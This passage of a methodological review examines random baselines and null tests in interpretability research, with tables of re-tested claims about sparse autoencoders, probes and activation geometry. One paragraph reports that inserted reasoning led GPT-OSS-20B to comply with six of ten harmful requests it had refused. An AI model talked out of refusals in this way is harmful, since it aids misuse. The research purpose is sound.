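where C is the population covariance and g is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. The draws tend to follow the directions in which activations vary most, so they overlap more than isotropic ones. Their typical cosine is about

1 / √PR

where PR is the participation ratio of C. With a participation ratio of 40, this is 0.16, ten times the isotropic value at width 4,096.

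Changing the random baseline can reverse a conclusion. In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing GPT-2's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions changed the model's predictions far more than moving the activations the same distance in an isotropic random direction. Researchers described the reconstruction errors as pathological. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison on about 2 million tokens with covariance-matched random directions in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). In layer 6, these directions changed the predictions about as much as the reconstructions did. In other layers the match varied, but their effects were generally closer to those of the reconstructions than the effects of isotropic directions were. Much of the apparent pathology came from comparing the reconstructions with isotropic directions, which have unusually weak effects.

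Lee and Heimersheim also corrected a flaw in an earlier covariance-matched baseline, which moved each activation towards a random target. This partly erases the original activation, which has a large effect of its own. Their baseline instead adds the difference between two random draws. Adding the difference between two real activations had nearly the same effect, which suggests that the covariance accounts for most of the effect.

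The stricter null also weakened some of the evidence for sparse autoencoders. Changing GPT-2's activations along the autoencoders' feature directions always had more effect than changing them along random isotropic directions. Whether it also had more effect than changing them along covariance-matched random directions depended on the type of autoencoder and on how many features it used at once.

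A direction that fails to beat this null may still be meaningful. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is a mixture of real features. To beat the null, a direction must then matter more than such a mixture, which is much harder than mattering more than noise.

Covariance matching is especially useful for testing claims that two things are unrelated. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* claims that the brain prepares and executes movements in orthogonal subspaces. With many neurons, isotropic random subspaces would be nearly orthogonal anyway. The study instead drew 10,000 random subspaces from the covariance of the recordings to estimate the overlap expected from the dimensionality of the data.

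Drawing random directions from the sample covariance also requires enough samples. With 100 texts, all these directions lie within the same 99 dimensions, so their typical cosine is at least 0.10. If the population covariance were the identity at width 4,096, the correct value would be 0.016, and the inflated baseline would make a real but weak relation between two concepts look like chance. A researcher can instead estimate the covariance from a larger set of texts, as long as the tokens are of the same kind as those in the test.

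### When every random direction looks alike

Massive activations can make a covariance-matched null useless even with unlimited data. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, nearly all random draws point along it, so no cosine can be significantly higher than chance. This happened in the comparison of ethics and morality in Qwen2.5-7B, and Reblitz-Richardson found the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B but not in OLMo-3. The null cosine in the table is the value that 5% of random pairs exceed.

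| Model | Variance in the largest coordinate | Participation ratio | Null cosine | Participation ratio after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 1.4% | 43 | 0.26 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 1.5 | 0.90 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 0.995 | 39 |

The null cosines are about what the participation ratios predict. But a coordinate with 59% of the variance could not by itself lower the ratio below about 1.9. The reported value of 1.0 implies that most of the other variance in Qwen is correlated with that coordinate, unless the two figures come from different sets of tokens.

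Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to leave out the tokens that attract most of the attention, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and then recompute both the concept directions and the null. This raised the participation ratio to 39 for Qwen and 89 for Llama. OLMo-3 has no dominant coordinate, so a sound remedy should leave the conclusions about it unchanged, and standardising did.

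Standardising can also distort the data, because it removes real differences in variance along with the unwanted ones. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson instead removed every coordinate with more than 5% of the variance. The two methods gave conflicting results on whether the direction for refusing a request lies within a subspace of moral concepts. After standardising, the projection onto the subspace was 0.20, above the controls at 0.10. With the large coordinates removed, the projection was 0.21, below controls of 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no repair of the null is enough in such a case, and that the researcher should change the prompt format or measure at a different token.

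A low score can mean either that the structure is absent or that the method cannot detect it. A positive control can distinguish these cases by applying the test to something that should pass. Reblitz-Richardson left out each of several moral-concept directions in turn and projected it onto the subspace of the others. If the test works, these projections should be clearly larger than those of random directions.

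At OLMo-3's control token before the reply, known moral directions had projections between 0.40 and 0.47, while 5% of covariance-matched random directions exceeded 0.557. The known moral directions did not stand out from random ones there, so a low projection for the refusal direction would not have been evidence that it is unrelated to morality.

The null was high because the activations at that token had a participation ratio of only 14.7. In such a narrow space, a random direction typically has a projection of about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 onto a three-dimensional subspace, about the same as the moral directions had. Massive activations were not the cause this time, since the largest coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance and standardising lowered the null only to 0.52. Measuring at other tokens would help, because the participation ratio over the content of the prompt was about 40 or more.

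However, a low participation ratio is only a warning sign. At the corresponding token in GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was also low, but the moral directions reached 0.53 against a null of 0.48, so the positive control passed.

Reblitz-Richardson also compared the directions for refusing and for judging a request as immoral at the control token. Their cosine in OLMo-3 was 0.10, while 5% of random pairs had a cosine above 0.41. With a null this wide, roughly a third of random pairs would have a cosine of 0.10 or less, so the result is consistent with two unrelated directions. Reblitz-Richardson interprets it as active separation, but evidence of that would require a cosine smaller than almost all the random ones.

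The covariance-matched null can reveal a false confirmation when it is not saturated. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that made harmful requests seem increasingly excusable. The activations moved steadily along the refusal direction towards compliance, and the model complied with six of ten requests it had previously refused. But the activations moved as far along about one in five random directions (p-values of 0.17 to 0.23). The change in behaviour is still evidence, but the movement along the refusal direction adds little to it.

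All these results come from a single research programme, which demonstrated each problem in only one or two models. The paper also describes only the errors that Reblitz-Richardson caught, so it cannot show how many errors the checks miss.

### Untrained networks

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has false findings like those in the neuroscience study that gave their paper its title. In that study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues test for similar false findings in interpretability by comparing a trained network with copies that have random weights.

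The original version, from December 2025, trained linear probes on the average activation in each layer of BERT-base to classify 1,000 film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative, and measured their accuracy with ten-fold cross-validation. The probes were much more accurate than guessing at every layer, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on 20 randomly re-initialised copies of the network, though the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

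They also trained probes to label each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than the random copies, and they beat the copies by much less than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common label.

The number of random copies limits how small a p-value these tests can produce. With 20 copies, the minimum is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, so a layer is significant at the 5% level only if it beats all of them. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value of 0.0042 for the 12 layers of BERT-base, and no layer could reach that however large its advantage. The revision of November 2026 uses 100 copies, which lowers the minimum to 0.0099, but reaching 0.0042 takes at least 239 copies.

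Without a correction, the chance that at least one of 12 independent layers will by luck beat all 20 random copies is 44%. The result for parts of speech is more convincing than this figure suggests, because the layers that passed were in the middle of the network, where earlier studies had also found probes most accurate.

Testing the network as a whole requires fewer copies. At each layer, a researcher can express the accuracy of all 21 networks in standard deviations from their average, then keep each network's highest value across layers. If the trained network has the largest of these 21 values, the p-value for the claim that at least one of its layers is better than random is 0.048, with no further correction.

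The random baseline for sentiment was in effect a classifier based on word counts, so the result does not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and at BERT-base's width of 768 these vectors are nearly orthogonal. Averaging them over a review therefore preserves much of the information about which words it contains. The random layers above keep a lot of this information because each adds its output to the activation instead of replacing it. A probe can then learn that "superb" and "dreadful" predict different labels.

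Each probe had 900 training texts at width 768, so few that it could fit almost any labels. With so few texts, errors in the probe's weights may have hidden part of the trained network's advantage. More texts would make the comparison more precise.

A network with random weights is the right baseline for testing whether training made a property easier to read from the activations. Testing whether the activations contain information about the property at all requires only a comparison with shuffled labels. Neither comparison shows whether the network uses that information.

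In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m and randomised only the layers above them. They then trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from place names in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset. R² (the share of variance explained) was about 0.45 for the raw embeddings and 0.38 after the random layers. The original text gave the first value as 0.12, even though it described 0.38 as a decrease, and the revision corrects this. Much of what a probe can learn about location is therefore already in the embeddings, and the random layers remove only some of it.

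By the final layers, the trained network beat the randomised ones by about 25 standard deviations. The rank-based p-value with 20 copies would still be 0.048, but a gap this large can't plausibly be luck. The gap may still be small in practical terms, and Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement as slight. For example, if the random copies' R² had a standard deviation of only 0.002, a gain of 0.05 would equal 25 standard deviations.

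A trained layer can also beat the random layers without improving on the embeddings. For example, a final layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random value of 0.38 but not the embeddings' 0.45. A researcher would need to show that the later layers beat the raw embeddings too before claiming that the network builds a better map of the world as it processes a name.

Random weights can also serve as a baseline for methods other than probes. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* uses them to test sparse autoencoders. For large models, Méloux and colleagues suggest nulls that need less compute, such as re-initialising a single block or randomly rotating the activations at one layer. Differences of means, principal components and linear probes with an ordinary ridge penalty all rotate with the data and give the same scores. Rotating the activations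 can therefore test claims about individual coordinates, but not claims about how well these methods separate two classes.

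## How often do published findings survive correction?

Nobody has measured how often published findings survive correction. No published audit appears to count how many interpretability papers compare their sample size with the width, report an uncertainty, use shuffled labels or random weights as a baseline, or correct for multiple tests, and no one seems to have re-run a random sample of the field's findings. According to *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a proposal for a team to do such work, there had been no systematic effort to verify empirical papers in AI safety. Existing re-tests show how findings can fail, but they mostly cover claims that somebody had a reason to doubt, so they can't be used to estimate the failure rate across the field.

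### Audits of the literature

The closest thing to an audit is by Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*. They checked ten well-known interpretability papers for a section stating the assumptions under which an experiment identifies a cause, and found none. Five papers treated a validation score, such as how faithfully a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as causal evidence without stating those assumptions, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, and one person coded them.

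In their second audit, two coders checked 30 papers and again found no such section. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Neither audit counted sample sizes or random baselines.

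Surveys of explainable AI, a broader field, have examined how researchers evaluate their explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that 58% evaluated their method quantitatively and 33% offered only anecdotes. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports the result stated in its title. A quantitative evaluation can still lack a baseline, so these figures are weak evidence about statistical errors.

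*Mechanist* (2026) tested an AI system by having it try to reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers, but the test was meant to grade the system's experiments, and a failed reproduction could be the system's fault. Some tools for handling multiple testing are also still missing. Maleki and colleagues list a framework for testing many candidate circuits as future work.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

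Some of the most detailed re-tests have examined sparse autoencoders, whose units are called latents. Researchers score a latent automatically by having a language model describe the texts that activate it, then having a model predict from that description where the latent is active. They have often taken high scores as a sign that the latents correspond to something the network learned.

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies used the weights from before training, and others replaced each trained weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. As a control, the researchers gave the trained network a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent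 representation.

The researchers scored 100 latents per autoencoder. In the largest model, the results for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The results for trained and random networks differed more in small models. Autoencoders trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results in the two models where the researchers tried this, so too little data did not explain these results.

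The latents from random and trained networks did differ. Those from random networks tended to respond to one token, such as "trainers" or "papers", which is easy to describe. In the trained network, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. One in the eighth layer of the largest model responded to phrases about economic development. The average score doesn't reflect this difference because a latent scores well if it is easy to describe, however simple it is.

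Two earlier comparisons had favoured trained networks. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that the scores separated trained from random one-layer models, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because its useful concepts need not be rare, whereas useful concepts in language usually are. They changed their paper's title from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to one about the metrics, and they state that autoencoders may still capture more from trained networks.

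### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Another baseline keeps the trained network and randomises part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed each of these in turn at random values and trained the other on 500 million tokens. In a third version, they trained the decoder directions but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

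| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probe accuracy with one latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but they choose the best baseline separately for each measure, and no single baseline matches the fully trained autoencoder on all of them. Across three layers of two models, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the differences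 that weren't significant may also be real.

The most successful baseline is also much less random than it sounds. Its constraint lets each latent's cosine with its starting point fall to 0.8. At that limit, the latent can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting point, whereas two random directions at this model's width of 2,304 typically have a cosine of 0.02. Training could therefore move each latent a long way towards a real feature without breaking the constraint.

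The single-latent probing test is easy to pass for a different reason. The probe uses whichever of the autoencoder's 73,728 latents has the largest difference in average between the classes. If the latents were random directions, the best one would have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given concept. With isotropic noise and class means 8 standard deviations apart, a probe using that latent would be 64% accurate.

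Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth type recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered only three of the 3,200. Since the data contained enough information to recover nearly every feature, that failure came from the training method.

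These results make a high score weaker evidence of a learned feature, but they don't show that trained autoencoders find nothing. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's main experiments with open autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They reproduced basic feature extraction and steering but urged major caution about the broader claims.

### Testing many latents at once

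A researcher who tests 32,768 latents for a link with sentiment at the 5% level should expect about 1,640 false positives. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, corrects for this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but no link to the labels beyond what the originals provide. A logistic regression then uses the originals and the copies together, and each latent gets the score

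W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|

A latent without a link of its own is equally likely to have a positive or a negative score, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The method keeps latents above the lowest threshold t that satisfies

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and kept 129. The 10% limit on false discoveries is only approximate here, because the copies are generated as if the data were Gaussian, while latents are mostly zero.

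The result doesn't support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, because the procedure limits false positives but not false negatives. A latent can fail because its link is weak or because another latent carries the same information. The result also depends on one random set of copies, so repeating the procedure with new copies would show which of the 129 are stable.

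### Concept activation vectors

Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018, are an older form of linear probe. A researcher trains the probe to separate the network's activations on pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations on random pictures. The probe's weights form the vector. The score for a class, such as zebra, is the fraction of zebra pictures for which moving the activations slightly along the vector would raise the network's zebra output.

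A high score alone is weak evidence. If the output is a linear function of the activations, a step along any given direction has the same effect on every picture, so even a random direction scores exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures, and tested whether the average score differed from 0.5.

The runs share the same concept pictures, so they also share any sampling error in those pictures. Suppose the concept has nothing to do with the class, the output is linear, and each run takes the difference of means between equal numbers of concept and random pictures. With 500 runs, about 91% of such concepts would test as significant, and more runs would raise that percentage. A better test replaces the concept pictures with random pictures, repeats the whole procedure for many such sets, and compares the real concept's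 average score with theirs.

Méloux and colleagues list three later re-tests of methods that use concepts to explain networks. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) found that explanations depend heavily on the dataset that supplies the concept examples. Piratla and colleagues (2024) found high variance and recommended reporting uncertainty. Nicolson and colleagues (2025) found that a concept's vectors can be inconsistent between layers, mix in related concepts and depend on where the concept appears in the picture. More pictures would reduce the variance but would not fix the other problems.

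### Truth, space and time

Most problems with claims about truth directions have come from the choice of statements. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. That year Levinstein and Herrmann re-tested such probes on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and found that they often failed. In 2024 Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation. They found one direction that tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements, and another that reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two, and adding more affirmative statements would not fix this. Training on both kinds lets a probe separate the directions, so the original claim survived in modified form.

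Burns and colleagues (2022) had proposed a way to find truth without labels, called contrast-consistent search. It gives the model each statement in two versions, one marked true and one marked false, and trains a probe that outputs probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for them. The loss is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

which is small when the probe confidently gives the two versions opposite answers. At width 4,096, a linear probe can bring this loss close to zero for almost any labelling of about 2,000 pairs, so a low loss is no evidence of truth at that sample size.

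More pairs prevent such memorisation, but properties other than truth can also have opposite values in the two versions. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that probes for arbitrary properties can reach the same low loss. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt at random, the method often learned to detect the word. Von Klinski and colleagues' tests of lie detectors showed a similar weakness in labelled probes.

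Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could read the coordinates of places and the dates of events from Llama 2. They had already tested the probes on regions left out of training, where the probes did worse but still better than chance. The directions the probes found are real, but probes alone don't show that the network builds a map, as the test on Pythia by Méloux and colleagues illustrates.

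### The longer record in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have faced the same shortage of samples for longer. *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit* (Williams and Linderman, 2021) describes recordings of about 1,000 neurons over about 600 trials, which give 499,500 pairwise correlations to estimate. The eigenvalues in those recordings fell off quickly, so the effective rank was low and the main conclusions could still be sound.

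Stringer and colleagues recorded the responses of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex to 2,800 natural images, which provides a closer parallel to activation spectra. With cross-validated PCA, they found that the variance of the j-th component fell roughly as 1/j. In their theory, this is close to the slowest decay that still lets the neural response vary smoothly with the image.

Pospisil and Pillow re-analysed the data in 2024 with estimators designed for recordings with more neurons than trials. They still found a broad, power-law-like spectrum, but two exponents fitted better than one, with a steeper decay in the later components. It is plausible that cross-validated PCA had made the spectrum look too flat, because it removes the noise from each variance but measures the variance along estimated components, which mix strong and weak directions. If the decay steepened from 1/j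 to j^(−1.5) after the 100th of 2,800 components, for example, the first 100 would hold 76% of the variance instead of 61%.

Small samples can inflate published effects, as large re-tests of brain imaging show. In 2022 Marek and colleagues pooled data from about 50,000 people and found that even the strongest replicable correlations between brain measures and behaviour were only about 0.16. A typical study had about 25 participants. At that size, a correlation must exceed 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level, so a study that detected a true correlation of 0.16 would overestimate it by a factor of at least 2.5. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.16 takes about 300 people.

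A true finding can fail to replicate. Button and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the median neuroscience study had a 21% chance of detecting a true effect. If half of the hypotheses tested in such studies were true, about 81% of the significant findings would be true, but fewer than one in five would be significant again in a new study of the same size. The share of findings that survive re-testing therefore depends on the sample size of the new studies.

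In 2016 Eklund and colleagues ran standard brain-imaging analyses on scans of resting people, in which there was no task effect to find. Some methods produced false positives in up to 70% of analyses instead of the intended 5%, largely because they made wrong assumptions about how neighbouring points in the brain are correlated. Larger samples would not have prevented this error. As with random-weight networks, it became visible only when researchers ran the full analysis on data without the effect.

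### The re-tests side by side

In the table, "weakened" means a smaller or narrower claim remained after the correction, and "vanished" means the evidence no longer supported the claim. Data are confounded when the property of interest varies together with something else.

| Claim | Re-test | Outcome | Main cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language models converge, by CKA | Gröger and colleagues: shuffled pairs | Weakened, disputed | Too few samples, selection |
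| They converge, by shared neighbours | Gröger and colleagues: shuffled pairs | Survived | – |
| Image classifiers resemble MEG recordings | Murphy and colleagues: debiased CKA | Vanished | Too few samples |
| Variance in mouse visual cortex follows one power law | Pospisil and Pillow: new estimators | Weakened | Too few samples |
| Concept activation vectors explain classifiers | Ramaswamy, Piratla, Nicolson and their colleagues: other data and layers | Weakened | Too few samples, confounded data |
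| Hierarchical concepts are orthogonal | Golechha and colleagues, Park: random and shuffled vectors | Weakened | Weak baseline |
| Concepts lie in low-variance directions | Acharya and colleagues: random directions | Weakened | Weak baseline |
| Autoencoder errors are unusually harmful | Lee and Heimersheim: covariance-matched directions | Weakened | Weak baseline |
| Autoencoder features improve probes | Kantamneni and colleagues: stronger ordinary probes | Weakened | Weak baseline |
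| High autoencoder scores reflect the network's training | Heap and colleagues: random weights | Weakened | Weak baseline |
| High autoencoder scores reflect learned directions | Korznikov and colleagues: random parts | Weakened | Weak baseline |
| Autoencoder features can steer models | Ronge and colleagues: open replication | Survived | – |
| Training makes sentiment easier to read in BERT | Méloux and colleagues: random weights | Vanished | Weak baseline |
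| Training makes parts of speech easier to read in BERT | Méloux and colleagues: random weights | Weakened | Weak baseline |
| Pythia's layers build a map of places | Méloux and colleagues: random layers | Weakened | Weak baseline |
| Curves in PCA plots reveal how training proceeds | Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein: random walks | Weakened | Weak baseline |
| Probes work best just after a concept stops rotating | Henry: layers at similar depth | Vanished | Weak baseline |
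| A harmfulness direction reverses refusals | Reblitz-Richardson: 20 random directions | Vanished | Weak baseline |
| Ethics and morality share a direction in Qwen | Reblitz-Richardson: covariance-matched directions | Vanished | Preprocessing |
| Months form a circle | Storan and colleagues: shuffled labels | Survived | – |
| Stars lie on a sphere | Storan and colleagues: more components | Weakened | Selection |
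| Inner layers beat the output layer in EEG models | Jeon and colleagues: separate validation data | Weakened | Selection |
| Steering vectors act on the meaning of answers | Gao and colleagues: rearranged letters | Weakened | Confounded data |
| Lie detectors detect truth | Von Klinski and colleagues: truth against compliance | Weakened | Confounded data |
| Probes tell true statements from false | Levinstein and Herrmann: negated statements | Weakened | Confounded data |
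| Unsupervised probes find truth | Farquhar and colleagues: irrelevant words | Weakened | Confounded data |
| Probes read learners' proficiency | *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*: other collections | Weakened | Confounded data |
| Activations encode belief states | *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*: separate sequences | Survived | – |
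| Probes detect a model's errors | *The Knowing-Saying Gap*: grouped splits | Survived | – |
| Probe scores hold at the chosen layer | *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*: fresh test data | Survived | – |

Of the 30 claims, six survived, 19 weakened and five vanished. Too few samples was a main cause in only four of the 24 that weakened or vanished, and these are the ones that more data could at least partly fix. Twelve weakened or vanished because of a weak baseline alone. These causes are not always easy to separate. For example, the sentiment probes on BERT also had few training texts.

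Six out of 30 is not an estimate of how many published findings would survive, because critics choose claims that look suspicious, and a re-test that overturns a claim is easier to publish than one that confirms it. Suppose that 70% of all findings are sound, and that critics re-test 10% of the sound ones and 40% of the others. Only 37% of the re-tested findings would then be sound. If 40% of the confirmations and 80% of the refutations reached publication, the published survival rate would be 23%, even though every re-test was correct.

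Self-checking creates a bias in the other direction, because researchers may drop a claim that fails their own test before publishing it. Three of the six findings that survived were tested in the same papers that reported them. The rows are also not independent, since some research groups appear several times. And because the table collects statistical problems, it will contain many claims that had them.

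Replication rates from other fields can't be used to estimate how often interpretability findings survive correction, because replication is a different test. SCORE, a seven-year project in the social sciences, replicated only about half of the papers it tested with new data, according to the blog post *Score* (2026). Most of the re-tests in the table changed the baseline or the analysis instead, and a claim tested against a weak baseline can still replicate on new data. An estimate for interpretability would need a random sample of findings, with corrections fixed in advance and every outcome published. With 100 findings, the survival rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.
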